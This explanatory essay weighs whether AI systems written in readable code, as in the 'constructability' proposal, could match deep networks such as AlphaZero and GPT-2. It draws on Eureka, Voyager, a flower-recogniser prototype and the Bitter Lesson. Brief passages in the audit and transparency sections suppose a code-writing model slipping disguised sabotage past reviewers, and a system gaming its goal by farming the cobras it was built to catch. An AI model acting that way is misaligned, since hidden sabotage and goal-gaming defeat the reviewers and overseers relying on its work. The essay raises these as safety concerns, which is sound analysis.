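# Can systems built from readable code match deep neural networks?

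## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from data, and few people can say what any one of them is for. An ordinary program consists of instructions and data that people can read, test and change a piece at a time. Spelling checkers, older chess engines and the autopilot of the moon landing were ordinary programs, while the systems that now write essays and computer code are deep networks. Whether readable programs could ever match deep networks matters to AI safety because engineers can inspect a readable program for faults before anyone relies on it.

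In April 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, proposed in *Constructability* that language models should write AI systems in plain code for people to review. They thought the crux was whether anyone could code a system that beats AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, or GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used the term "non-connectionism scalability" for the question of how far models have to be connectionist, rather than "something more modular and explainable", for their performance to be "general and human-like".

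The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes connectionism as a movement in cognitive science that hopes to explain human intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks. A connectionist system stores its knowledge in the strengths of many connections between simple units. A plain-coded system runs on source code and data that a person can read and edit, and uses no large trained network at run time. A hybrid system combines explicit code with trained networks at run time. The question of scalability is whether systems without large networks keep gaining ability as people add to them or stop improving.

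### How a network computes and learns

A unit multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. If a unit receives 3 and 2, with weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Under a common rule, a unit with a negative sum passes on zero. If the second weight were −0.25 instead, the sum would be 1, which the unit would pass on unchanged. A deep network stacks many layers of such units, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in their 1988 critique of the approach, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, that the weights are a network's "only form of memory".

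Gradient descent is the usual way to find good weights. In *microgpt*, a 2026 guide to a complete miniature language model, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy explains the idea with two numbers. Let the error be L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so that L = 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004, and raising b by the same amount raises L by 0.002. These rates of change, 4 and 2, are the gradients. To reduce the error, the training program lowers both numbers slightly, a by twice as much as b, and repeats the calculation from the new values. A real network has millions or billions of weights. Backpropagation finds a gradient for each one by working backwards from the error through every addition and multiplication, multiplying the rates of change along each path.

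Karpathy's program has 4,192 weights, which start out random, and its data are 32,000 first names. For each position in a name, it outputs a probability for every possible next letter. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the letter that actually followed. There are 26 letters and a marker for the end of a name, and assigning equal probability to all 27 gives an error of about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the error is about 2.37, so the typical probability on the right letter has risen from about 4% to about 9%, and the program prints invented names such as "kaina" and "alerin". Nobody wrote rules about names into the program, such as where vowels go, and whatever it has learned about them is somewhere in the 4,192 weights.

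### The two systems to beat

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using a deep network and a tree search written in ordinary code. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a single value that estimates how the game will end. Before each move, the search runs simulations, 800 of them during training. Each simulation follows one line of play from the present position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the search adds that value to the average for every move on the path. After the last simulation, the search converts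 the number of visits to each move into probabilities, π.

The engineers gave AlphaZero the rules and no human games. It played against itself, starting from random weights. Each finished game had a result z of −1, 0 or +1, and gradient descent adjusted the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's estimate of the result, p its move probabilities and θ its weights. The squared difference penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The logarithmic term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last term, in which c is a constant, discourages very large weights. The search looks further ahead than the network, so its probabilities are usually better. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's, and the improved network then makes the next search better. For chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games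 on more than 5,000 specialised chips.

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. GPT-2 has no search and no game rules.

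Jay Mody's *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023), a programming tutorial, goes through the calculation, which uses a design called a transformer. For each token in the text so far, the program looks up a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest version) and adds a second list that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, in proportions that depend on both the weights and the text. A small ordinary neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the last token's list into a probability for each of the 50,257 possible tokens. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

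### Every network is already code

Neural networks are also code. Mody's version of GPT-2 runs in about 60 lines of Python, and Karpathy's 200 lines also cover the training of a small relative. A programmer could read either in an afternoon without learning why the model continues a sentence one way rather than another. The lines specify look-ups, multiplications and additions. What GPT-2 has learned about French or football is in the weights, which Mody's program downloads separately. Similarly, DeepMind used one network design and almost the same settings for AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and trained a separate copy for each game. Apart from the rules and the encoding of boards and moves, the chess and Go versions differ only in their weights. Pasting a model's weights into its source file would not explain them. The result would technically be plain code, but for GPT-2 it would contain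 more than a billion unexplained constants.

Fodor and Pylyshyn ran into the same difficulty when arguing about the mind. Ordinary computers can simulate networks, and a network of simple units can implement a classical machine that manipulates symbols, so calling a system one or the other means little until we specify the level of description. They chose the level at which a system's states stand for things in the world, and that choice works here too. A chess engine with a variable for king safety is readable at that level. GPT-2's 60 lines are readable only as arithmetic, and they contain no variable for anything people write about.

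Much of the remaining confusion comes from running three contrasts together: authored or learned, readable or distributed, modular or entangled.

A system's form does not depend on whether people wrote its content or a procedure learned it from data. Silver and colleagues mention older work by Beal and Smith, whose chess and shogi programs started with random piece values and learned better ones through self-play. The result was a short list of values that any player can read. Conversely, *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* presents a small network modelled on GPT-2 whose maker chose the weights by hand so that it would continue a pattern of a's and b's.

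In readable content, each item stands for one thing, such as a number for the value of a knight. In a distributed store, a pattern across many units encodes each thing, and a single unit means little on its own. The distinction is less clear when there are very many items. Silver and colleagues describe a shogi program that scored positions with a million features, each with its own learned weight. A person can look up any one of them, but hardly anyone could survey them all. Chess engines use tables of solved endings, which a program fills in by exhaustive analysis and which give the best move in every position with six pieces or fewer, sometimes seven. A person can check any entry but won't find a reason for the move there.

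A modular system has parts with stated jobs and narrow interfaces, so an engineer can test or replace one part alone. In an entangled system, changing one part has effects throughout the system. Systems made of neural networks can be modular. Segerie and Gédéon built a small flower recogniser from tiny trained networks for petals, stems and other features. When they replaced the petal network with one they had trained separately, they saw no noticeable drop in accuracy.

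| System | Authored or learned | Readable or distributed | Modular or entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based chess engine (Stockfish in 2016) | Mostly authored | Readable | Modular |
| Decision tree | Learned | Readable while small | Branches largely separate |
| AlphaZero | Search authored, network learned | Search readable, network distributed | Two modules, one of them entangled inside |
| GPT-2 | Learned, within an authored design | Distributed | Entangled |

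Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, comes closest to the ideal of plain code. People devised the features used in its 2016 version, including material, pawn structure, king safety and the bishop pair. The program scored a position by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Even there, automatic tuning helped set the weights, as Silver and colleagues note. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. An algorithm usually chooses the questions from data, but a person can follow the steps in a small tree and correct one branch without changing the others.

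AlphaZero is already a hybrid system, so the crux, read literally, would let someone "beat AlphaZero with a hybrid" by training AlphaZero for longer. Segerie and Gédéon rule this out in a footnote. The hybrids they have in mind use shallow networks for very narrow tasks, with training data that make it unlikely the networks have learned anything more complex, and the fewer such networks the better. AlphaZero does not qualify, because its network is deep and holds everything the program has learned about good play.

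It also matters who or what wrote the program. People wrote the 2016 version of Stockfish, whereas Segerie and Gédéon want a language model to write code that then runs without the model. One reader of their post remarked that anybody who has an AI tool write a text-matching pattern to replace a trained classifier is already doing this. Both kinds of program are plain-coded, since the definition concerns only what happens at run time, but they are evidence for different claims. If a deep network wrote a readable program that beat GPT-2, that would show that a system can have GPT-2's ability without containing a network, but it would leave open whether people could have found such a program without networks. A program that sends its hard cases to a language model while it runs is a hybrid, even if the rest of its code is readable.

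### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The question needs a specified task, and "beating AlphaZero" could mean at least two. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that programs made for one game had worked well in chess and shogi, whereas no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go. It credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. A good chess engine might therefore beat AlphaZero at chess, but matching AlphaZero as a learner would take one readable design that becomes strong at chess, shogi and Go when given only their rules. People who disagree about the answer sometimes have different tasks in mind.

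A comparison should also describe the information each side received. AlphaZero had the rules, an encoding that matched the board's grid, and the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration. Stockfish had an opening book, endgame tables and decades of human refinement. This information is harder to list for a program written by a language model, because the model's training data may well include the source code of published engines, which also counts as information.

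A careless comparison is most likely to go wrong over how much computation each system uses when it runs. In the 2017 chess matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish, each program had one minute per move, but the hardware differed. AlphaZero ran on a machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and examined about 80,000 positions a second. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads and examined about 70 million. Allowing both programs the same number of positions would favor AlphaZero, whose network does far more work on each one, while allowing them the same amount of arithmetic would probably favor Stockfish. No choice is neutral, so an experimenter should at least report all of these figures.

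Size raises a similar problem. At four bytes each, GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes, while its training text takes up 40 gigabytes. A program that stored all of this text and looked things up in it would consist of readable data, but it would be more than six times as large as the network. It might satisfy someone who cares only about readability, but it would not show that explicit code can hold the same knowledge in a comparable space.

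One plain-coded program could beat AlphaZero at Go, and another could predict text better than GPT-2, without either being "general and human-like", because neither AlphaZero nor GPT-2 fits that description. AlphaZero is superhuman, but each trained copy plays only one game. GPT-2 has a broader range but is weak. It can answer questions, summarise and translate a little without training for any of those tasks, but it scored 70.7% on a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, where people score above 92%. OpenAI reported that it sometimes wrote about fires under water, and that only about half of its samples on familiar topics were reasonable. A lack of plain-coded programs that match these systems would also be inconclusive, because such programs may be impossible or too few people may have had the time to write them.

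In a comment on their post, Segerie and Gédéon ranked possible degrees of success. The most modest was a transparent program that filters CVs without using protected characteristics. Next came a readable counterpart of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, then a household robot that cannot learn, and then readable programs that match GPT-4 and models that did not yet exist. They were aiming for the robot, which they did not consider a general intelligence but thought would be useful enough.

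## The case for building AI in plain code

Segerie and Gédéon want to build AI systems the way programmers change a shared codebase, with language models doing most of the programming. They call the method constructability, or "AI safety via pull request". A pull request lists the lines to add or delete and usually gives a reason for the change. Colleagues comment on it, automatic tests run, and the change goes in only if it passes both the review and the tests, whereas nobody reviews the changes that gradient descent makes to a network's weights.

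### How the loop would work

The work starts with a plain program, possibly written by a language model, that does its job badly. When the program fails at something, a language model writes a pull request to fix the failure. Automatic tests check the affected module, other language models review the code, and people audit the result. If the change passes, it becomes part of the program, and the process repeats with the next failure.

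In a reply to a commenter, the proposers sketched how this might work for the game of Go. KataGo, a strong Go program with a deep network, would identify the moves that lost a game and predict better ones. A language model would explain why each is better, and another would turn the explanation into code. After enough rounds, the resulting program would contain many ideas about Go, each with its own lines of code and history.

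A step of gradient descent can make any change that lowers the error, but a person or model must be able to express a pull request's change in readable code. The proposal depends on there being enough such changes to reach high performance.

Segerie and Gédéon expect four benefits. The system would be transparent, because programmers could set out in one part of the code how it assesses its situation and what its goals are. If a system built to catch cobras started farming them, a reviewer would see it. The system would also be editable, so if a program that scores CVs had begun to mark down words associated with women, an engineer could find and delete that rule without retraining anything. People could oversee the system by using language models to review the code and by testing each module separately. Version control, which programmers already use to record changes, would let anyone trace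 when and why a behaviour entered the program.

The model that writes the code would still be a powerful deep network, and Segerie and Gédéon don't think anyone can guarantee that it is safe. They would confine it to a laboratory and release only the audited program. This would require an international agreement to keep all powerful AI systems in laboratories, and they admit that the world is not heading that way. For a robot, they would also test each change in a simulated world first. They think a complete simulator is too hard to write in plain code, so the simulator would be another deep network, but the finished robot could run without it.

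Segerie and Gédéon cite SQLite, a database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code, as a model for the audit. But one reader pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. If sabotage can pass for an honest mistake, reviewers can't rule it out without ruling out all bugs. Strict rules on what kinds of code the model may write could make that easier. Segerie and Gédéon assume for now that they can neglect deep deception by the model, and they rate their argument for safety as weaker than their argument for feasibility.

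### Were the programmers just too slow?

People tried for decades to write programs that play Go well or recognise objects in photographs, and deep networks outperformed those programs. Segerie and Gédéon accept this but argue that people write code slowly and not especially well, so the failures may reflect a shortage of labour.

Watson, the IBM program that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 100 person-years to build by their estimate, and Google's codebase took 600,000, from 30,000 engineers working for 20 years. They also quote a forecast by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that the developer of a leading language model in 2030 could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million years of human work. The code would not necessarily have to grow as the system improved. The chess program Stockfish gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed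 about the same length.

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the reinforcement learning pioneer, Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar idea, based on economics. Sutton is known for the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods given more computing power have kept beating methods built on human knowledge. Patel suggested that this held because computing power grew exponentially and the number of researchers didn't. Once AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers will grow as fast as the supply of computers, and hand-built solutions might become worth the effort.

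Sutton was unconvinced. He replied that anyone with such researchers already has general AI, and that if they are not superhuman, the knowledge they impart won't be either. He added that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by learning from experience, without human knowledge. His point about superhuman knowledge seems too strong, because programs can outperform the people who write them. Stockfish plays chess far better than its programmers because it applies their ideas to millions of positions a second. Sutton also acknowledged that the bitter lesson describes the past 70 years and need not hold for the next 70.

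Patel's question prompted Tomas B. to open a forum discussion in *Tomas B.'s Shortform*. One participant thought an army of superintelligent programmers could hand-code a chatbot, at enormous cost, but that it would fail in situations unlike those it was built for. They challenged anyone who disagreed to write a function that counts the palm trees in a photograph from its pixels. Another expected AI-written rules to do well where data are scarce, because Newton's laws predict the motion of the planets better than a network that has seen 10,000 examples. Someone else asked why a developer with that much AI labour wouldn't use it to improve deep learning.

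Readable programs could be possible even if they were never the cheapest option, so the question about spending is only about what developers would choose to do. Counting palm trees is the more serious problem, because extra programmers help only with knowledge that somebody can express, and people who count palm trees without effort can't say how they do it. Language models can now do some of the work where the knowledge is already in words. Garrido-Merchán (2025), in *GOFAI meets Generative AI*, uses them to develop expert systems, which are programs that hold specialist knowledge in explicit form.

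### Eureka and Voyager

Segerie and Gédéon cite two systems in which a language model wrote code for an agent, but both systems still relied heavily on a neural network.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour so that training can favour high-scoring behaviour. Good ones are hard to write. In an older experiment that Segerie and Gédéon recall, researchers spent two hours writing one for a backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than one learned from about 900 human judgements.

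*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for robots. Given code describing a simulated environment and a description of the task, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates. The program used reinforcement learning to train a policy, the rule by which the robot picks its next action, on each candidate and measured how well that policy did the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with a record of how each term in it had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. The process ran for five rounds. One of the functions, for turning an object in a robot's hand, rewards the right orientation and keeping a fingertip close to the object, and penalises spinning it too fast. Anyone who reads code can follow this function and change how much each term counts.

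GPT-4's reward functions matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on all 9 tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in another, which is 83% overall. The tasks came out at about the time GPT-4's training data ended or later, so it probably wasn't reproducing published answers. However, it generated up to 400 candidates per task over five separate runs.

Eureka also produced a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. The reward function defines good spinning, but the knowledge of how to move the fingers is in the policy network's weights. Segerie and Gédéon want the language model to write "explicitly all the agent's code" instead. That is a much bigger step than they make it sound, because scoring a performance is usually far easier than giving one. However, coding agents have since written complete policies for some tasks.

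*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is closer to what they have in mind. It uses GPT-4 to write programs that play Minecraft, a game of exploring, gathering materials and making tools. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's situation, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a JavaScript function to do it. If the function fails, GPT-4 gets the error message or a report from the game, for example that the player needs two more planks, and tries again. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. Voyager saves the functions that work in a skill library, and later functions can call them.

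Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents that Wang and colleagues tested. It made a diamond tool in one run out of three, and none of the other agents made one. The researchers then put the player in a new world with an empty inventory and set four unfamiliar tasks. With its library, Voyager completed every task in all three attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed once. AutoGPT, another agent, failed all twelve of its attempts on its own but succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library. So the library's code contained useful knowledge that a different agent could use.

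Even so, GPT-4 took part in every one of these tests, dividing the tasks into steps and writing new code as it went, so Voyager is a hybrid system that includes a very large network. Voyager also didn't have to see or control a body, because an existing programming interface gave it the game's state in words and numbers and carried out its commands. Wang and colleagues say they weren't trying to solve perception or motor control. *VoyagerVision* (2025) later investigated what other kinds of input, such as images, would add. Segerie and Gédéon would have people check the whole library before release, remove skills such as "Combat humans" and stop the agent from learning afterwards. To test that plan, someone would have to switch GPT-4 off and see how well the library performs alone.

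### The flower recogniser

Segerie and Gédéon chose photographs for their own prototype, although photographs are about the least promising material for explicit rules. They wanted to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, by first identifying each object's visible parts.

The process the researchers proposed begins with an ontology, a chart of which parts make up which things. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to add to one, a picture at a time, and the results were sensible. For instance, Claude placed a construction company's details and safety warnings under "signs posted", and the signs under "temporary fence". But the chart kept growing in proportion to the number of pictures, and the researchers worried that it would become too large to manage.

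The recogniser covered a single ImageNet category, mostly daisies. In its very small chart, a flower has a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head consists of petals around a disk. Four small networks detected the petals, disk, leaf and stem. A tiny network combined the petal and disk detectors into a detector for flower heads, and another combined the head, leaf and stem into the final answer.

| Component | Its own weights | Accuracy |
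|---|---|---|
| Petal, disk, leaf and stem detectors | 960 each | About 90% each |
| Flower head, from petal and disk | 25 | 85% |
| Whole flower, from head, leaf and stem | 25 | 76% |
| One ordinary network trained on the whole task | About 1,000 | 92% |

The test set was balanced between flowers and other pictures, so guessing would have got 50% wrong. The assembled recogniser got 24% wrong and the ordinary network 8%, so dividing the task into named parts tripled the errors. The assembled system was also larger. Segerie and Gédéon describe both systems as having under or about 1,000 weights, but for the assembled system that limit applies to each part, and the parts add up to about 3,890.

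The result was better for modularity. When the petal detector was replaced with one that had started from different random weights and learned from slightly different data, accuracy hardly changed and the rest of the system needed no retraining. The detectors had learned from single parts against a black background, yet some could find those parts in complete photographs. Segerie and Gédéon also show a picture on which the petal detector works and the disk detector doesn't, so an engineer would know which detector to repair.

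However, a part may not do what its label says. In the discussion under Manifund's *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, an appeal for money to continue the work, Gédéon reported that one part had at some stage "learned the wrong task". The small network above it had adapted. They corrected the fault, but it shows that good overall accuracy can't confirm that a petal detector is detecting petals, so someone has to test each part separately.

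Very little of the prototype was plain code. The chart was explicit, but every detector was a trained network. The pictures of separate petals and leaves came from Segment Anything, a deep network that outlines the objects in an image. Segerie and Gédéon had hoped that a language model would sort the outlined pieces into petals, disks and so on, but the models were too unreliable, so they sorted them by hand. They therefore tested only whether a recognition task can be split into named parts. They found that it can for one kind of flower, but with a considerable loss of accuracy.

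A reader of the post asked for a proof of concept with text. The reader suggested rebuilding one of the smallest TinyStories models, which write simple children's stories, and then changing the code to guarantee something about how the parents and children in the stories behave. This would have been a better test because it is much closer to GPT-2 and includes a change that is hard to make in a network.

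The Manifund appeal included a "Constructible GPT", a language model made of understandable parts. It also proposed using five randomly chosen ImageNet categories and replacing the networks that combine the detectors with plain code. One commenter was willing to contribute but expected the project to fail, and thought fully plain-coded systems impractical for the kinds of AI that worried them most. They saw more value in splitting one big model into several smaller ones. Both they and Gédéon expected this split to cause the greatest loss of performance, which would make writing a petal detector in plain code the easy part. The page lists the project as unfunded, with $0 raised. Segerie and Gédéon have since given a seminar talk on the idea, and a recording was posted in February 2026, but no write-up of the larger study seems to have appeared.

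### Allied proposals

Other researchers also want AI made of parts that people can understand, though they would accept different things as success.

Segerie and Gédéon model the end result on Comprehensive AI Services, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A household robot, for instance, might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Drexler argued that general ability could come from a growing collection of services with limited tasks, including developing new services, rather than from a single agent with its own goals. He would consider the approach successful if the collection covered everything a general agent could do. Each service could be a deep network, so Drexler could be right even if plain code doesn't scale at all.

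Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed cognitive emulation in 2023. Its founders wanted systems that reason in steps people would recognise and rely as little as possible on unexplained networks. They would consider a system successful if it had roughly human abilities and its builders knew the limits of those abilities in advance. Like Conjecture, Segerie and Gédéon rely on combining parts, but they describe Conjecture as more interested in making a powerful language model.

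In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By his standard, a system succeeds if it learns unfamiliar tasks from about as little experience as a person needs, so superhuman play after millions of practice games would be weak evidence of intelligence. He favours program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits a handful of examples, and would use a neural network to guide the search. That makes the search a hybrid of code and network, although the program it finds might run without a network.

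*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025), by the independent alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, describes a plan to produce a model of the world that people can interpret and that is separate from any agent acting on it. The plan would succeed if it produced such a model for people to study and use, so the model wouldn't have to outperform AlphaZero at any task.

In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) proposes letting networks learn whatever they can, then having them export the knowledge as code with a mathematical proof attached. A person writes a formal specification of what the code should do, and an AI system writes the code and the proof. A proof checker of about 300 lines then verifies the proof, so nobody has to read the code or the proof. In November 2025 Tegmark reported success rates of 82% for the programming language Dafny, 44% for Rust and 27% for Lean.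 He conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge.

If Tegmark is right, stronger models would make plain code more feasible, and Segerie and Gédéon are relying on this too. They ask only for code that people can read, which they expect to be far easier than the proof Tegmark asks for. His method must also start from a formal specification. Programmers can write one for a sorting routine, but nobody has one for what a daisy looks like.

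## The case that networks are needed

Critics of plain code draw several arguments from the long record of hand-written programs losing to programs that learned from data. Some of these arguments are that human programmers can't write down what the program would need to know. Segerie and Gédéon can accept much of this, since they want language models to write the code. It would be a much bigger problem for their proposal if no readable program could hold that knowledge, whoever wrote it.

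### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that methods that make use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In Sutton's account, researchers were slow to learn this because they treat computing power as fixed during a short project, so adding what they know about the subject looks like the obvious way to improve the program. This helps at first, but progress later levels off, partly because the added knowledge complicates the program and makes extra computing power harder to use. The breakthrough then comes from somebody who scaled up search or learning.

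His cases are chess, Go, vision and speech. In vision, researchers once looked for edges, or for "generalized cylinders", simple solids they hoped to combine into the shapes of objects. Modern networks build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image, and a few assumptions about which changes to a picture don't matter.

Speech recognition is the most informative case because the method changed twice. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical methods won. Rogers (2026) quotes Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research: "Every time I fire a linguist,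 the performance of the speech recognizer goes up."

Deep networks took over speech recognition only around 2010. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, compared old and new systems on recorded telephone conversations. Both used a Markov model and learned from the same 309 hours of speech. The new system used a deep network to judge which of the model's states a sound came from, while the old one used mixtures of bell curves. The new system got 18.5% of the words wrong and the old one 27.4%. With 2,000 hours of speech, the older method's error rate fell to 18.6%. By 2016 a Microsoft system had an error rate of 5.8%, about the same as professional transcribers. The linguists' rules had lost to statistics long before deep networks arrived. The networks then beat a statistical model that few people would have called readable,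 and no readable program was included in that comparison.

Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson calls for computation and search, which their method would use heavily, but not for deep learning. People usually read the lesson differently. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, for instance, treats every neural network as an example of it. But the reply fits much of Sutton's original text. He names search and learning as the methods that scale and doesn't require a neural network for either. He also says that learning played little part in the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

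The rest of the essay gives less support to systems built from readable code. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents. The flower recogniser's chart contains only what people discovered long ago, so it goes against this advice whether Claude or a botanist types it in. If a coding agent instead tried thousands of changes to a Go program and kept the ones that won games, the discoveries would come from the method. Whether constructability follows Sutton's lesson therefore depends on whether the pull requests come from this kind of search or from what people already know.

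Sutton doesn't defend deep networks in his later statements either. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he wasn't sure whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson, because they rely on massive computation but also on "lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He also complained that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, and attributed good generalisation to researchers who keep adjusting the design until it works.

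The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports Sutton's view that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention. Ordinary generative models produce variations but don't evaluate them. He considers some systems capable of true discovery, including AlphaZero and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The article attributes the difference to feedback, since code either passes its tests or fails them. A loop of pull requests also has all three steps, so by this standard it could make discoveries.

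Sutton would probably object to the audited program that Segerie and Gédéon want, because it would stop learning on release. Hu Hanyan (2026), a Chinese journalist, reported a talk in Shanghai that July in which Sutton said that AI should learn while it runs, like a baby, from its own actions, observations and rewards. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives Sutton's reason, which he calls the big world hypothesis: the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. But the objection isn't specific to code, since it also applies to GPT-2, whose weights are fixed.

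### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and never "an old little lovely house", though most couldn't state the rule they are following. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we know more than we can tell. Counting palm trees depends on the same kind of knowledge, so a programmer has no stated rules to turn into code.

According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. MYCIN, the best-known program of this kind, still performed well. In a 1979 evaluation on ten cases of meningitis, specialists rated 65% of its prescriptions acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the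 medical faculty. But somebody had already done the tacit part of the job by examining the patient and typing in the findings.

A language model has read far more than any programmer, but mostly what people managed to put into words. Whatever else it has learned is in its weights. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, points out that drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that models of similar complexity could explain their reasoning step by step. If they are right, a language model that tries to write what it knows as code will have the same problem with tacit knowledge as a programmer.

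Being unable to state perceptual knowledge is much less of a problem when code is developed by trial and error. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that consists of more than 6,000 simple comparisons, such as whether the region of the eyes is darker than the cheeks below it. A training algorithm picked the comparisons from a huge number of candidates and arranged them in 38 stages, each of which can reject a patch of the picture. Each comparison is explicit and small enough to check, though most probably mean nothing to a reader. Networks have since done better. The detector shows that explicit code can contain perceptual knowledge that no person could state, but it doesn't show how capable such code can become.

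### Examples instead of instructions

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Karpathy argued that for many real problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is much easier than writing the program. The programmer assembles the data and a rough network design, and training fills in the rest. He also saw practical advantages in networks, which repeat a few simple operations, take about the same time and memory on every input, and can be trained jointly so that they work better together. He expected people to face a choice between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

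Machine translation followed the pattern he described. Early commercial systems used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists had written. Around 1990 IBM researchers began estimating translation probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Later systems stored large tables of matching phrases with a probability for each pair. Google replaced a system of this kind with a deep network in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports that the network made 60% fewer errors on average than the older system when people compared their translations of simple, isolated sentences.

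That result is stronger evidence against readable systems than anything in the history of speech recognition. A phrase table is plain data, and an engineer can look up its translations of "petit déjeuner" and correct the entry. The table was also learned from examples, as the network was, so it didn't lose because people were too slow to write it by hand. However, the result counts against only one simple kind of readable content, and a phrase table is far from the best program anyone could write.

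Collecting examples now also takes a lot of work, though it may still be easier than programming. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill developers want in a leading model takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations. He also estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

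Karpathy's argument is about effort, so AI programmers weaken it by making code easier to write. A coding agent can test its drafts on the same examples that would be used to train a network. Gradient descent still gets more information from them, because each example gives a direction in which to change every weight, whereas a failed test often leaves the agent to guess what went wrong. This advantage would remain however easy programming became.

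### Cyc, the longest attempt by hand

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and later continued it at his company, Cycorp. He wanted to make expert systems less brittle. In his example, a medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles because it had rules about spots but none about what a car is. Lenat's staff would write down the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because everybody has it. He expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, sometime in the 1990s, it would learn the rest by reading.

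Cyc's staff entered knowledge as assertions in a formal language. Given that every tree is a plant and that plants eventually die, its inference program can conclude that trees eventually die. Cyc keeps assertions that would otherwise conflict in separate contexts, so vampires can exist in the *Dracula* context but not in the biology one. General theorem proving was far too slow with so many assertions, so the engineers added over a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules.

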